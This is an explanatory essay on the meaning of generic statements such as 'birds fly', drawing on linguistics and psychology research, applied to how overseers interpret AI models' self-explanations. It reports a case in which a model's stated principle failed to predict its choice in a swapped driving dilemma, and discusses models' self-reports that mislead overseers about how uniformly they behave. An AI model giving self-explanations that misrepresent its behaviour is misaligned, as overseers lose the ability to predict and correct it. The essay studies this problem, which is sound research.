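# Generic statements in AI models' explanations of themselves, and what readers infer from them

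## Generic statements and self-explanations

A generic statement is a generalization that doesn't specify how many cases it covers, such as "birds fly" or "ravens are black". Linguists and philosophers have argued for about fifty years about what such sentences mean, and psychologists have studied what people conclude from them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers in generic statements, and people read these explanations partly to predict what a model will do next.

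Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly". Since penguins are birds, a reader can infer that the model would also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use this imagined exchange in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to introduce a way of scoring explanations by the predictions people draw from them.

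The reason in the example, that all birds can fly, is a universal statement, so a single flightless bird makes it false. Anyone who accepts it and accepts that penguins are birds must also accept that penguins can fly. A model that gives this reason and then answers "no" when asked whether penguins can fly has contradicted itself.

Now suppose the model's reason is "birds can fly", without the "all". Most people accept that sentence even with penguins in mind, a puzzle that opens Cohen's survey of the field, *Genericity* (2022). The model can therefore answer "no" about penguins without contradicting what it wrote. A reader may still have predicted "yes", but "birds can fly" supports only a default inference, which the reader should withdraw if the case turns out to be an exception. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives the textbook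 example. We can infer that Tweety flies from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", until we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

The reader's prediction failed because the reason was false if the model said "all birds can fly", but if it said "birds can fly", the reason was acceptable and the same prediction failed because the reader applied it to a case it did not have to cover.

Nearly everyone knows that penguins do not fly, so the second mistake seems easy to avoid with birds. Someone reading a model's account of its own behavior has no familiar exceptions like this to draw on.

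### Kinds of general statement

The relevant distinctions here are between generic, habitual, quantified and universal statements. Universal statements are a type of quantified statement, and habitual statements are closely related to generics about kinds.

| Term | Meaning | Two examples | Does one exception make it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic statement | A generalization with no stated quantity | "Birds fly"; "Ravens are black" | Usually not |
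| Habitual statement | A generic about what one individual regularly does | "Mary jogs in the park"; "I decline such requests" | Usually not |
| Quantified statement | A generalization that states how many or how often | "Most birds fly"; "Some ravens are white" | Only with words such as "all" or "always" |
| Universal statement | A quantified statement that admits no exception | "All birds fly"; "Every raven is black" | Yes |

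Unlike quantified statements, generics can't be used to answer the question "how many?" If someone asks how many ravens are black, "most of them" and "all of them" are both answers, but "ravens are black" is not. The linguist Greg Carlson made this observation in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* uses it to introduce the topic.

A generic differs in meaning from the same statement with "most" added. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it, and they reject "books are paperbacks", though more than eighty percent of books are. What makes a generic true is still disputed, and rival theories appeal to normal members of the kind, probabilities, stereotypes or rules.

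Listeners do respond to the absence of a word like "all" or "some". *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) builds on a 2002 experiment by Susan Gelman and colleagues with adults and children aged four and over. Participants heard an unfamiliar fact about "all bears", "bears" or "some bears", and then met a new bear. They extended the fact to the new bear most readily after "all bears", less readily after "bears", and least readily after "some bears".

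Spotting a generic takes some care, because no known language has a word or ending that only generics use. "Tigers are striped" is generic and "tigers are on the front lawn" is not, although the two sentences have the same grammar. Two checks help:

- Put a wider category in place of the subject. If tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, but striped tigers do not make it true that animals are striped. The generic fails this check.
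- Insert "usually". "Tigers are usually striped" stays close to the original, while "tigers are usually on the front lawn" makes a quite different claim.

The second check needs "sometimes" in place of "usually" for sentences such as the one about mosquitoes.

Some sentences that look like generalizations describe a kind as a whole. "Dodos are extinct" is true of the species, not of any individual dodo. Likewise, "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" is about the origin of the crop, not about where a particular potato grew. Linguists call these direct kind predications and use "characterizing generics" for sentences such as "birds fly", which generalize over the members of a kind. Only characterizing generics raise the problem of exceptions such as penguins, because direct kind predications don't lead readers to make predictions about individual members.

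Habitual statements move the generalization from members of a kind to occasions in one individual's life. "John smokes a cigar after dinner", an example from Mari, Beyssade and Del Prete, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on genericity, describes no particular evening. It describes what John usually does once dinner is over. Usage differs on the label. Cohen (2002), in *Genericity*, an earlier article with the same title as his survey, lists "Mary jogs in the park" among the generics beside "ravens are black", whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the separate word "habitual". The shared structure matters more than the label. On the most common analysis, both contain a silent operator, Gen, that behaves much like "typically" and links two parts. The restrictor picks out the cases under discussion, and the matrix gives the property that those cases typically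 have:

- "Ravens are black": Gen x [x is a raven] [x is black]
- "Mary smokes after work": Gen e [e is a relevant event, involves Mary and comes after work] [Mary smokes in e]

The restrictor fixes the statement's scope, the set of cases the speaker means it to cover. In "ravens are black", the noun supplies the restrictor. In the sentence about Mary, the words supply only part of it, and "relevant" stands for the unstated rest, so the listener has to decide whether an evening when Mary has bronchitis counts. A model's statement "I avoid taking active measures" names no class of situations, so the reader has to supply the whole restrictor.

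Some generics can also be read as rules. "Boys don't cry" can express a norm, and the fact that many boys cry doesn't refute it. A model's statement "I avoid taking active measures" can likewise be read as a principle the model endorses or as a description of what it does. Only the description gives a reader direct grounds for predicting the model's behavior.

### Three forms of self-explanation

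A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of why it gave an answer or how it behaves. The term doesn't imply that the account is correct or that the model arrived at it by looking inward. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use it for the task of explaining one's own behavior, "without implying that it does so via introspection or privileged access".

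Self-explanations come in three forms, which differ in what the model has written before it explains itself. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes its steps and then gives an answer that depends on the question and those steps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step" to prompt for it. Asked whether eagles can fly, a model might write that eagles are birds, birds can fly, and the answer is therefore yes.

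In a post-hoc explanation, the model first answers "yes" and then justifies the answer without changing it, perhaps by saying that birds can fly. Chain-of-thought text comes before the answer and can shape it, so Chen and colleagues expected it to reveal more about how the model decides than a justification written afterwards. Both kinds of explanation can contain the same general statement, and readers can face the same question about which cases it covers.

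Some self-reports describe how a model behaves in general rather than explain a particular answer. For instance, someone might ask the model whether it would give up a correct answer when a user pushes back, misuse a tool, or lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studies such reports. (Its subtitle uses "generic" in another sense, for self-reports that would fit AI assistants in general as well as they fit the model that gives them.) Karvonen and colleagues distinguish general reports from explanations of a specific behavior, and the two call for different evidence. A researcher can check an explanation of one answer by editing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes, but checking a report such as "I correct users who are wrong" requires a sample of many conversations. Both still count as self-explanations because a reader can use either to predict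 what the model will do.

### Who reads them, and why they need predictions

An overseer is a person or a second model that reads a model's explanation to judge or predict the model's behavior. Overseers include developers who test a system before release, outside auditors, and users who must decide whether to rely on an answer. Hong and Roth used both people and language models as overseers. Each overseer saw a question and the model's answer, first without the explanation and later with it, and predicted the model's answer to a counterfactual question, a changed version of the original. One way they changed questions was to swap the quantity word, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

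Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, will require providers to supply systems that the law classes as high-risk in a way that lets the people overseeing them "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation. Understanding a limitation means knowing something about cases that have not come up yet.

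An overseer who has both the model and the new input could run the model instead of predicting its behavior, as Karvonen and colleagues concede about their own prediction test. Predictions are useful when nobody can run the case in advance, which is true of most cases for deployed models. Blandfort and Pawar note that behavioral evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet. The gap is widest for long tasks in which the model uses tools and deals with several parties, because such tests are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Developers may then rely on what the model says about itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives a similar reason for training models to report the general behaviors they have learned, because reliable reports could help developers find problematic behaviors more easily.

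Overseers cannot read an explanation for every input. Chen and colleagues call doing so inefficient and tedious, and want explanations that carry over to inputs the reader has not seen. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also argue that people benefit from an explanation chiefly by learning how the model generalizes around a given input. The need to carry over to new inputs favors general statements. "Eagles have strong wings" explains the answer about eagles but gives the reader little basis for predictions about sparrows, and even less for penguins. "Birds can fly" lets the reader make a prediction about every bird, though some of those predictions will be wrong.

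### The argument in five steps

The concern about generic self-explanations rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models explain themselves in generic statements, which modest evidence can support.
2. Readers take generic statements to cover nearly all cases.
3. Readers apply those statements to new cases without looking for exceptions.
4. The model's behavior has exceptions among those new cases.
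5. So overseers predict more uniform behavior than the model shows.

The argument gets its force from the gap between its first two premises, since speakers can assert a generic on little evidence but listeners infer a great deal from it. Both ideas come from research on ordinary sentences about animals and other familiar kinds. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and reports that people accept generics on little evidence and sometimes even agree that "all ducks lay eggs", though male ducks don't. Premise 1 adds the claim that models talk about themselves in generics.

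Premise 3 is separate from premise 2, because a reader could believe that "birds fly" covers nearly all birds and still ask whether an odd-looking one is an exception. Premise 4 is only about the model. If a model writes "I decline such requests" and declines them all, a reader who took the sentence as universal has made no wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues describe a case that shows how the steps could occur. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the two groups, so that staying on course would kill the women, and the model swerved into the men. Five other models that had read the explanation all predicted this second choice incorrectly.

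The case also shows a limit of the argument. GPT-5.2 may tend to avoid active measures, and this dilemma may have been one of the exceptions, in which case the predictors read a usable generic statement too broadly. Or perhaps the principle played no part in either choice and the sex of the victims decided both. Then the explanation was false, and reading its scope more carefully would not make it true.

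## When people accept a generic statement

People accept "lions have manes" more readily than "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes, since only adult males have them. A rule based on how many lions fit each description would therefore favor "lions are male". "Mosquitoes carry malaria" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" are harder cases for such a rule, because people accept both although few mosquitoes carry either disease.

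These examples show that whether people accept a generic does not depend only on prevalence, the share of a kind's members that have the stated property. Rival accounts add different conditions. Some are truth conditions, which specify when the sentence is true, and others are acceptance conditions, which predict whether people will agree with it. The two can differ because people may accept a false sentence by mistake.

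### Counting members and comparing kinds

The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed that a generic is true if it meets either of two conditions based on probability. "Tigers are striped" meets the absolute condition because a tiger picked at random is more likely than not to be striped. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" meets the relative condition because a mosquito picked at random is more likely to carry the virus than another insect picked at random.

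Only members that have the property or one of its relevant alternatives are counted. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, illustrate this with "ducks lay eggs". The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of reproducing, such as giving live birth. Male ducks do neither, so the absolute condition requires only that most female ducks lay eggs.

Most bees are sterile workers, yet "bees are sterile" sounds false. Cohen therefore required the probability to hold in every salient subgroup of the kind, which excludes this sentence because queens are not sterile. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie objected that the requirement also rules out true generics such as "bees reproduce", since workers do not reproduce. The relative condition faces a different counterexample, "humans are autistic", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits to Leslie. The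 condition makes this sentence true because humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals are, but hardly anyone would accept it.

Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz replaced the two conditions with one graded measure of how assertable a generic is, meaning how appropriate it is to say:

Assertability of "Gs are f" = P(f|G) − P(f|Alt(G))

P(f|G) is the probability that a member of the kind G has the property f, and P(f|Alt(G)) is the same probability for the alternatives to G that are relevant in context. The difference between them measures how distinctive the property is. For "Germans are right-handed", the difference is about zero because people of other nationalities are right-handed just as often, which would explain why the sentence sounds odd. If no alternatives come to mind, the second term is omitted and the measure is just the property's prevalence in G.

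The idea comes from research on learning. Rats learn to associate a tone with a shock when shocks are more frequent after the tone than at other times, even if no shock follows most of the tones. Van Rooij and Schulz think generics express associations that people learn in a similar way.

Kochari and colleagues tested the measure with pictures of invented animals from two islands, 25 from each. Participants rated sentences about the first island, such as "Hide Beetles from Genovesa have red wings", on a scale from 0 to 5. In both cases tested, 80 percent of the animals on that island had the feature. On the other island, either 80 percent had it or none did, so the formula gives 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The researchers translated these scores into expected ratings of 2.5 and 4.5. The 79 participants in the first study gave average ratings of 2.88 and 3.51. The contrast between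 the islands raised the ratings, but by much less than the formula predicts, and about half of the participants rated the two cases almost the same.

The formula also fails to explain why people accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus." If one mosquito in a hundred carries the virus and no other insect does, the formula gives 0.01, barely more than it gives for "Germans are right-handed." Van Rooij and Schulz therefore let the danger of a feature raise a statement's assertability too.

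### Normal members, default generalizations and characteristic properties

Other accounts do not rely on counting. Asher, Morreau and Pelletier hold that "dogs have four legs" is true when each dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it, so a dog that lost a leg in an accident is not a counterexample. The account also explains why default inferences, such as the one about Tweety, are reasonable.

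But it is not normal for a mosquito to carry a virus or for a shark to attack a swimmer. The account also has trouble with "ducks lay eggs", which its defenders usually say is only about female ducks. If speakers can restrict the sentence that way, the same restriction should make "ducks are female" true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg also found that people think an arbitrary duck is more likely to lay eggs than to be female. People who had only females in mind when they accepted "ducks lay eggs" should not make that mistake.

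Leslie holds that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which children have before they have language. This way of generalizing has no single threshold. People generalize from very few cases if the property is dangerous or otherwise striking, which would explain why they accept the generic about mosquitoes. They also consider what the exceptions are like. The exceptions to "lions have manes" include lionesses, which merely lack a mane. Lionesses are also exceptions to "lions are male", but here they have a definite alternative property, being female. Leslie argues that when exceptions have such a property, people read the generic as nearly universal and judge it false. Experiments have produced several cases that are hard for her view to explain, in which people decline to generalize a rare but dangerous property.

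The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues distinguish properties that are characteristic of a kind from those that are merely common among its members. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, even though many ducks never do it. Being over three years old is not characteristic of humans, and "humans are over three years old" sounds wrong although nearly all humans are. But people accept "cars have radios" even though radios are merely common in cars, which makes it hard to argue that they accept a generic only when the property is characteristic. Prasada and his colleagues treat such statistical generics as a separate type, and striking generics as another.

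People accept some of these types more often than others. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) collects acceptance rates from earlier studies: 96 percent for sentences like "tigers have stripes", 85 to 92 percent for "ducks lay eggs", 70 to 77 percent for "sharks attack people" and 38 percent for "books are paperbacks". The paper also describes a proposal that would bring striking generics closer to characteristic ones by reading them as statements about dispositions. On this reading, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" means that mosquitoes' biology makes them able to carry the virus, whether or not a given mosquito has it.

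### How far danger lowers the bar

Leslie's account and van Rooij and Schulz's account both rely heavily on danger. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested its effect in 2010, as described by Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues, using invented animals called morseths. Participants read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of morseths had silver fur and then judged whether "morseths have silver fur" was true. In one version they also read that the fur shed particles that made it impossible to breathe, and that no other animal on the island had such fur. Averaged over the five levels, people accepted the generic 68 percent of the time with these details and 55 percent without them. The gap was widest at 10 and 30 percent. The details made almost no difference to judgments of "most morseths have silver fur".

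The added details made the fur distinctive as well as dangerous, so the experiment, which appears to support Leslie, cannot separate the effects of the two. Bian and Cimpian later found smaller effects with the same design, and also extended it to habitual statements about individuals.

Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, ran three experiments and found that danger did raise acceptance, though only slightly:

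- In the first, 329 people rated sentences about pictured animals. Making the property dangerous raised the ratings about as much as three or four extra percentage points of prevalence.
- In the second, 289 people read descriptions such as one of stag beetles with a venomous sting that kills the skin. With prevalence at zero, moving from the least to the most dangerous property added at most half a point on a seven-point scale.
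- In the third, 321 people judged sentences true or false. Danger was worth almost ten percentage points of prevalence, which was still too little to get most people to accept a generic about a rare property.

It is fairly clear that the effect of danger is positive. Cella and colleagues reported no significant effect in 2022, but Mirabile and colleagues reanalyzed the data, including participants the original analysis had left out, and found a small positive one. It is less clear at what prevalence the effect occurs. Hermans and colleagues, in a 2026 study cited by Abassy and colleagues, found that danger changed how justifiable a generic seemed only at intermediate prevalence. If that is right, danger can't explain the mosquito example, where prevalence is very low.

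The textbook examples may also be less clearly true than theorists assumed. Mirabile and colleagues asked 199 people to judge some of them true or false. Everyone accepted "birds fly" and "dogs bark", but acceptance of five generics about rare dangers, including "sharks attack bathers", ranged from 47 to 96 percent. The philosopher Rachel Sterken goes further, arguing that such generics are false and that people accept them by mistake. One way to develop her view is to suppose that people greatly overestimate how many mosquitoes carry disease.

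### Prevalence and cue validity together

A rare property can still be a good clue to the kind. Cue validity is the probability that something belongs to the kind, given that it has the property. Suppose again that one mosquito in a hundred carries a virus and no other insect does. The prevalence is only 1 percent, but any insect with the virus must be a mosquito, so the cue validity is 100 percent. Cue validity therefore distinguishes this example from the one about right-handed Germans, though the distinctiveness formula gives the two almost the same score.

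In *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, Ryu, Yang and Park (2022) measured how prevalence and cue validity combine. They asked 360 people to rate the acceptability of 84 generics from Prasada's work, from −3 ("definitely reject") through 0 ("not sure") to +3 ("definitely accept"). Another 96 people rated either prevalence or cue validity. Those rating prevalence estimated, for example, how likely a duck they encountered was to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. Those rating cue validity judged how likely an egg-laying bird was to be a duck, from −3 to +3.

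The comparison with other birds matters because cue validity depends on which alternatives people consider. Ryu and colleagues asked the first group what they had compared each kind with, and used the most common answer as the comparison. For "dolls wear dresses", that was other toys, which gave a cue validity of 2.00. An earlier study that didn't specify a comparison found 0.47.

Twenty of the sentences place one category inside another, such as "dogs are mammals", and their acceptability mostly followed prevalence. For the other 64, which ascribe a feature to a kind, the researchers fitted this regression:

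A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity, each on the scale above. Three invented cases show how it works:

- P = 30 and C = 2: −1.81 + 1.20 + 2.32 − 0.60 = 1.11, so people should accept the generic.
- P = 30 and C = −1: −1.81 + 1.20 − 1.16 + 0.30 = −1.47, so they should reject it.
- P = 90 and C = −1: −1.81 + 3.60 − 1.16 + 0.90 = 1.53, so they should accept it.

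The negative last term means each factor matters less as the other rises. One more point of cue validity adds 0.86 to the rating at a prevalence of 30, but only 0.26 at a prevalence of 90. These results are approximate because the published coefficients have only two decimals. Rounding could shift the third result by almost a point, but would not change any result's sign.

Here are some of the classic sentences, with the average ratings that people gave and the acceptability that the regression predicts.

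| Statement | Prevalence | Cue validity | Acceptability, as rated | Acceptability, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lions have manes | 60 | 2.23 | 1.53 | 1.8 |
| Lions are male | 68 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 24 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 1.2 |
| Ducks lay eggs | 70 | 0.54 | 2.76 | 1.2 |
| Ducks are female | 52 | −0.91 | −0.30 | −0.3 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72 | −0.29 | −0.87 | 1.0 |

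The regression ranks the two lion sentences correctly, though people are unsure about "lions are male" rather than firmly rejecting it. It also predicts that people will accept the sentence about mosquitoes because of its cue validity. With the same prevalence and a cue validity of zero, the prediction would fall to −0.9. People put the chance that a mosquito carries malaria at 24 in 100, which fits the idea that they overestimate it, but under this formula an overestimate of that size would not be enough on its own to predict that they accept the sentence.

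The duck ratings show a weakness in the measure of prevalence. Participants gave a duck a 70 percent chance of laying eggs but only a 52 percent chance of being female, although every duck that lays eggs is female. Ryu and colleagues measured expectations instead of knowledge because they reasoned that experience shapes language (most pictures of lions, for example, show a mane). But people may expect a duck to lay eggs partly because they accept the statement "ducks lay eggs". The regression would then overstate the effect of prevalence on acceptance, because some of the correlation would come from the effect of acceptance on expectations.

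The regression fails most clearly on "Canadians are right-handed", which it predicts people will accept but they reject. They also reject "engineers are male" and "teachers are female". Ryu and colleagues suggest that people can easily think of human counterexamples, and that they avoid stereotypes. Prasada's explanation would be that right-handedness is not characteristic of Canadians. Together, prevalence and cue validity account for 55 percent of the variation in people's ratings of these 64 sentences, so other factors could also have a large effect.

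### How language models judge generics

In October 2026, Abassy and colleagues put the same questions to twelve language models: six small open models, four larger models that answer directly, and two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They also used 732 naturally occurring generics from an existing collection. No human acceptability ratings exist for these generics.

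The models combined prevalence and cue validity much as people do, with cue validity mattering most when prevalence was low. This pattern was weaker than in people. Of 48 estimates of how the two factors interact, 43 were in the same direction as in people, but only 14 of those were statistically significant. Almost every model also accepted statements more readily when the property was characteristic of the group. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians.

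Striking properties made little difference to whether the models accepted a generic, even though every model rated the sentences about dangers as the most striking. Leslie's account predicts that people accept a generic more readily when the property is striking. That effect has turned out to be small, so models and people may not differ much here.

To look for factors that the psychologists had missed, the researchers had the six small models explain their reasoning before giving a rating. Explanations that ended in acceptance tended to contain words such as "correct" and "fact". Those that ended in rejection often contained "not", "all", "misleading" and "implies all", which suggests that the models sometimes rejected a generic because they treated it as a universal statement. The researchers then asked all twelve models how factually accurate each sentence was and whether it was overstated.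 Factual accuracy became the strongest predictor of acceptance in almost every model, and it accounted for most of what the other factors had explained.

The researchers also changed the small models' internal activity. In each model, they found a direction that corresponded to judged accuracy, then moved sentences with low accuracy ratings to the position of highly rated ones along that direction. This raised acceptability in five of the six models, by up to 1.8 points on the scale from −3 to +3. Doing the same for strikingness changed acceptability by at most 0.07 points.

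This evidence makes it likely that the models use a judgment of truth when they rate a generic, but it does not settle what makes a generic true, which Cohen, Leslie and the others disagree about. Asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is close to asking whether it is acceptable, so a strong link between the two answers is not very surprising. The questions still differ, since the models rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they rated accurate. The models also agreed that most engineers are male but judged "engineers are male" inaccurate and overreaching. Nobody has asked people the accuracy question, so it is unknown whether they rely on judgments of accuracy as heavily as the models do.

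### What a speaker commits to

Someone who makes a generic statement is claiming some general connection between the kind and the property, but accounts differ on what that connection is. It may be that most members have the property, that they have it more often than members of other kinds, that normal members have it, or that it belongs to the kind as such. People use the same form of words for all of these, though the wording sometimes narrows the choice. "Madrigals are popular" sounds fine, while "a madrigal is popular" sounds wrong, and linguists have concluded that the form with "a" suits only properties that are somehow essential to the kind.

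Context can also change what a generic statement means. In Sterken's example, parents who teach a small child about cats by saying "cats are black" seem to claim that all cats are black, but a pupil who says the same when a teacher asks what colors cats come in claims only that some are. Sterken concludes that the strength of a generic depends on what the speaker intends and an ideal listener could recognize. Critics reply that this makes generics too flexible, since no intention could make "tigers don't have stripes" true.

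A listener who knows that a generic is true therefore cannot infer from that alone how prevalent the property is. In the ratings that Ryu and colleagues collected, "mosquitoes carry malaria" and "lemons are sour" are almost equally acceptable, at 2.26 and 2.25, but people estimated the prevalence at 24 for the first and 96 for the second. Their regression also predicts the same rating, 1.1, for a property with a prevalence of 30 and a cue validity of 2 as for one with a prevalence of about 82 and a cue validity of −1.

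Habitual statements can also be true of behavior that happens less than half the time. Suppose a model declines 30 percent of a certain type of request, while other models decline almost none. "I decline such requests" would be false under Cohen's absolute condition but true under his relative one. A user who expects a refusal after reading the sentence, as people who hear generics tend to, would be wrong about 70 percent of these requests.

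## How much readers infer from a generic statement

People who read a generic statement tend to assume that it holds in nearly every case. The psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman measured this in 2010, in the same paper as their test of danger. They compared how common people assume a property is after reading a generic with how common it has to be for people to accept the same sentence.

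They used invented animals such as lorches, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each participant did one of two tasks:

- In the truth task, people judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true at the same five prevalence levels as in the danger test, from 10 to 90 percent.
- In the implied prevalence task, people read "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them.

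*Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review of this research by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reports that people accepted the generic at an average prevalence of about 69 percent but inferred an average prevalence of about 96 percent from it. Another group did the same tasks with "most" added to the sentences, and their averages were 77 and 78 percent. Cimpian and his colleagues concluded that the gap is specific to generics.

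The 69 percent is an average of all the levels that people accepted, so it overstates how much evidence they needed. Someone who answered "true" at all five levels would score 50, even though 10 percent was enough for them. Someone who accepted the generic only from 50 percent upward would score 70. Participants sometimes accepted it at 10 or 30 percent.

Such a gap could distort information as it spreads. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, illustrate this worry with the sentence "nuclear plants are dangerous". People may accept it because of a few accidents, repeat it in those words, and leave others believing that nearly all nuclear plants are dangerous.

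The gap also appears when the sentences are about people. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies with 665 participants in total. The first repeated the original design with 112 adults and added a 100 percent level to the truth task. The gap was again large, at about two standard deviations. In the second, 213 adults read sentences such as "Xs sleep under trees" about either animals or groups of people. The gap was about the same size for both.

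Readers might infer less from a generic about people than from one about animals, because members of a human group vary more than members of an animal species. They might also accept a generic about people more easily, because stereotypes spread on little evidence. The third study found some support for the second idea. At a prevalence of 10 percent, participants accepted generics about human groups 17 percentage points more often than generics about animals. At 70 percent and above, they accepted generics about human groups somewhat less often than generics about animals. The fourth study, which used different sentences, did not show this pattern.

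The gap is smaller for accidental or temporary properties, as in "lorches have muddy feathers", because readers do not treat mud on one bird as strong evidence about the others.

### Accepting "all ducks lay eggs"

Readers know of no exceptions among lorches, so the experiments with lorches cannot show how readers treat known exceptions. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg tested universal statements about familiar animals in 2011. According to Neufeld and colleagues, adults accepted 78 percent of statements like "all tigers have stripes" and 51 percent of statements like "all ducks lay eggs". They accepted only 13 percent of statements like "all books are paperbacks", where the generic "books are paperbacks" also sounds false.

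Leslie and her colleagues concluded that people judge the "all" sentence as if it were the generic, and they checked several other explanations:

- People might not know the exceptions. But most participants correctly rejected "male ducks lay eggs". When they answered that question first, acceptance of the duck-type sentences fell from 51 to 19 percent.
- People might take the sentence to mean that all breeds of duck lay eggs. Only 1 percent of their paraphrases mentioned breeds or other subtypes.
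- People might be thinking only of female ducks. To discourage this, the researchers told participants that there are 431 million ducks in the world. Acceptance fell to 30 percent for the duck-type sentences and to 60 percent for the tiger-type ones.

Each check reduced the effect but did not remove it. Critics answer that the alternative explanations could together still account for the whole effect, since nobody ruled them all out at the same time. They also note that people use "all" loosely, to mean something like "very many".

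Their main objection is that speakers often restrict "all" and "every" to a set that the context supplies. In "There was rhubarb in the pie. Everyone developed a rash", "everyone" means the people who ate the pie. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and others tested this explanation in several languages. They presented stories, such as one about three white tigers in a zoo, and then asked about "all tigers", "all the tigers" or "each tiger". If people fall back on the generic, all three wordings should produce about the same number of errors. If people restrict the set, "all the tigers" and "each tiger" should lead them to consider only the tigers in the zoo, while "all tigers" need not. The results differed by wording as the second explanation predicts.

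So people probably don't mistake universal statements for generics. Whether or not they do, the drop from 51 to 19 percent shows that many participants, who already knew about male ducks, considered them only after a question brought them to mind. An overseer who knows of exceptions to a model's general statement may likewise overlook them without a reminder.

Readers may also forget qualifications. Leslie and Gelman found in 2012 that adults who read a sentence such as "most spiders shed their skin" tended to recall it as "spiders shed their skin", and rarely made the opposite mistake.

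### A threshold that the listener has to guess

*The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) offers a mathematical model that covers both sides of the gap. Quantified statements set a threshold on prevalence. "Some dogs bark" is true if the prevalence of barking among dogs is above zero, and "most dogs bark" is true if it is above 50 percent. In the model, "dogs bark" also means that the prevalence is above a threshold, but the threshold isn't fixed. The word "tall" is similar, because the height that counts as tall is different for a person and a building.

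Before hearing the statement, the listener has a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how common the property might be within the kind. If the property is laying eggs and the animal is unfamiliar, much of the prior's weight would be near zero, because many kinds of animal lay no eggs. Most of the rest would be near 50 percent, because only the females lay eggs in egg-laying kinds.

The generic then changes these beliefs. The listener treats every threshold between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true prevalence is x, the generic is true whenever the threshold is below x, and the chance of that is also x. A prevalence of 0.9 therefore makes the generic three times as likely to be true as a prevalence of 0.3 does. This gives the listener's new belief:

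Belief in x after the generic = x × prior(x) / m

Here m is the average prevalence under the prior, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The same formula gives the beliefs of someone who picks one member of the kind at random and sees that it has the property. So in this model, hearing "lorches have purple feathers" changes a listener's beliefs about prevalence in exactly the same way as seeing one random lorch with purple feathers.

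The speaker knows the true prevalence and chooses between saying the generic and saying nothing, which leaves the listener's prior belief unchanged. The speaker favors whichever option gives the listener a stronger belief in the true value, and the parameter λ (lambda) sets how consistently the speaker does so. The listener's belief in the true value after hearing the generic, divided by the prior belief in it, is x/m, where x is the true prevalence and m is the average prevalence the listener expected beforehand. The speaker therefore prefers the generic whenever x is greater than m.

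This rule explains several classic puzzles. Few mosquitoes carry malaria, but the share is higher than for animals in general, so the speaker says "mosquitoes carry malaria". About half of robins are female, as in nearly every other species, so the listener learns nothing from "robins are female" and the speaker is indifferent about saying it. Perhaps 95 percent of sharks never eat people, but for most animals the figure is close to 100 percent, so "sharks don't eat people" is a slightly bad thing to say.

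Tessler and Goodman tested the speaker's half of the model on thirty generics about animals. One hundred people said whether they agreed with each sentence, and 57 others estimated how common the properties are in various animals, which supplied the priors. Prevalence alone explained 51 percent of the variation in agreement, and prevalence with cue validity explained 73 percent. A version of the model with a single fixed threshold explained 93 percent, but it could predict only three levels of agreement. It predicted the same level for "tigers eat people" and "peacocks have beautiful feathers", although 69 percent of people agreed with the first and 99 percent with the second. The version with an uncertain threshold explained nearly all of the variation. These data show which generics people accept, so they support the listener's half only indirectly.

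### An assistant that declines 30 percent of requests

The model can be applied to an assistant that declines 30 percent of a certain type of request and writes "I decline such requests". For habitual statements, Tessler and Goodman measure how often something happens in a period of time, because "Mary climbs mountains" could describe a few climbs a year, while "John runs" would be odd for someone who ran three times last year. But each refusal answers a request, so the share of requests declined is a natural measure, and the model's version for generics about kinds applies.

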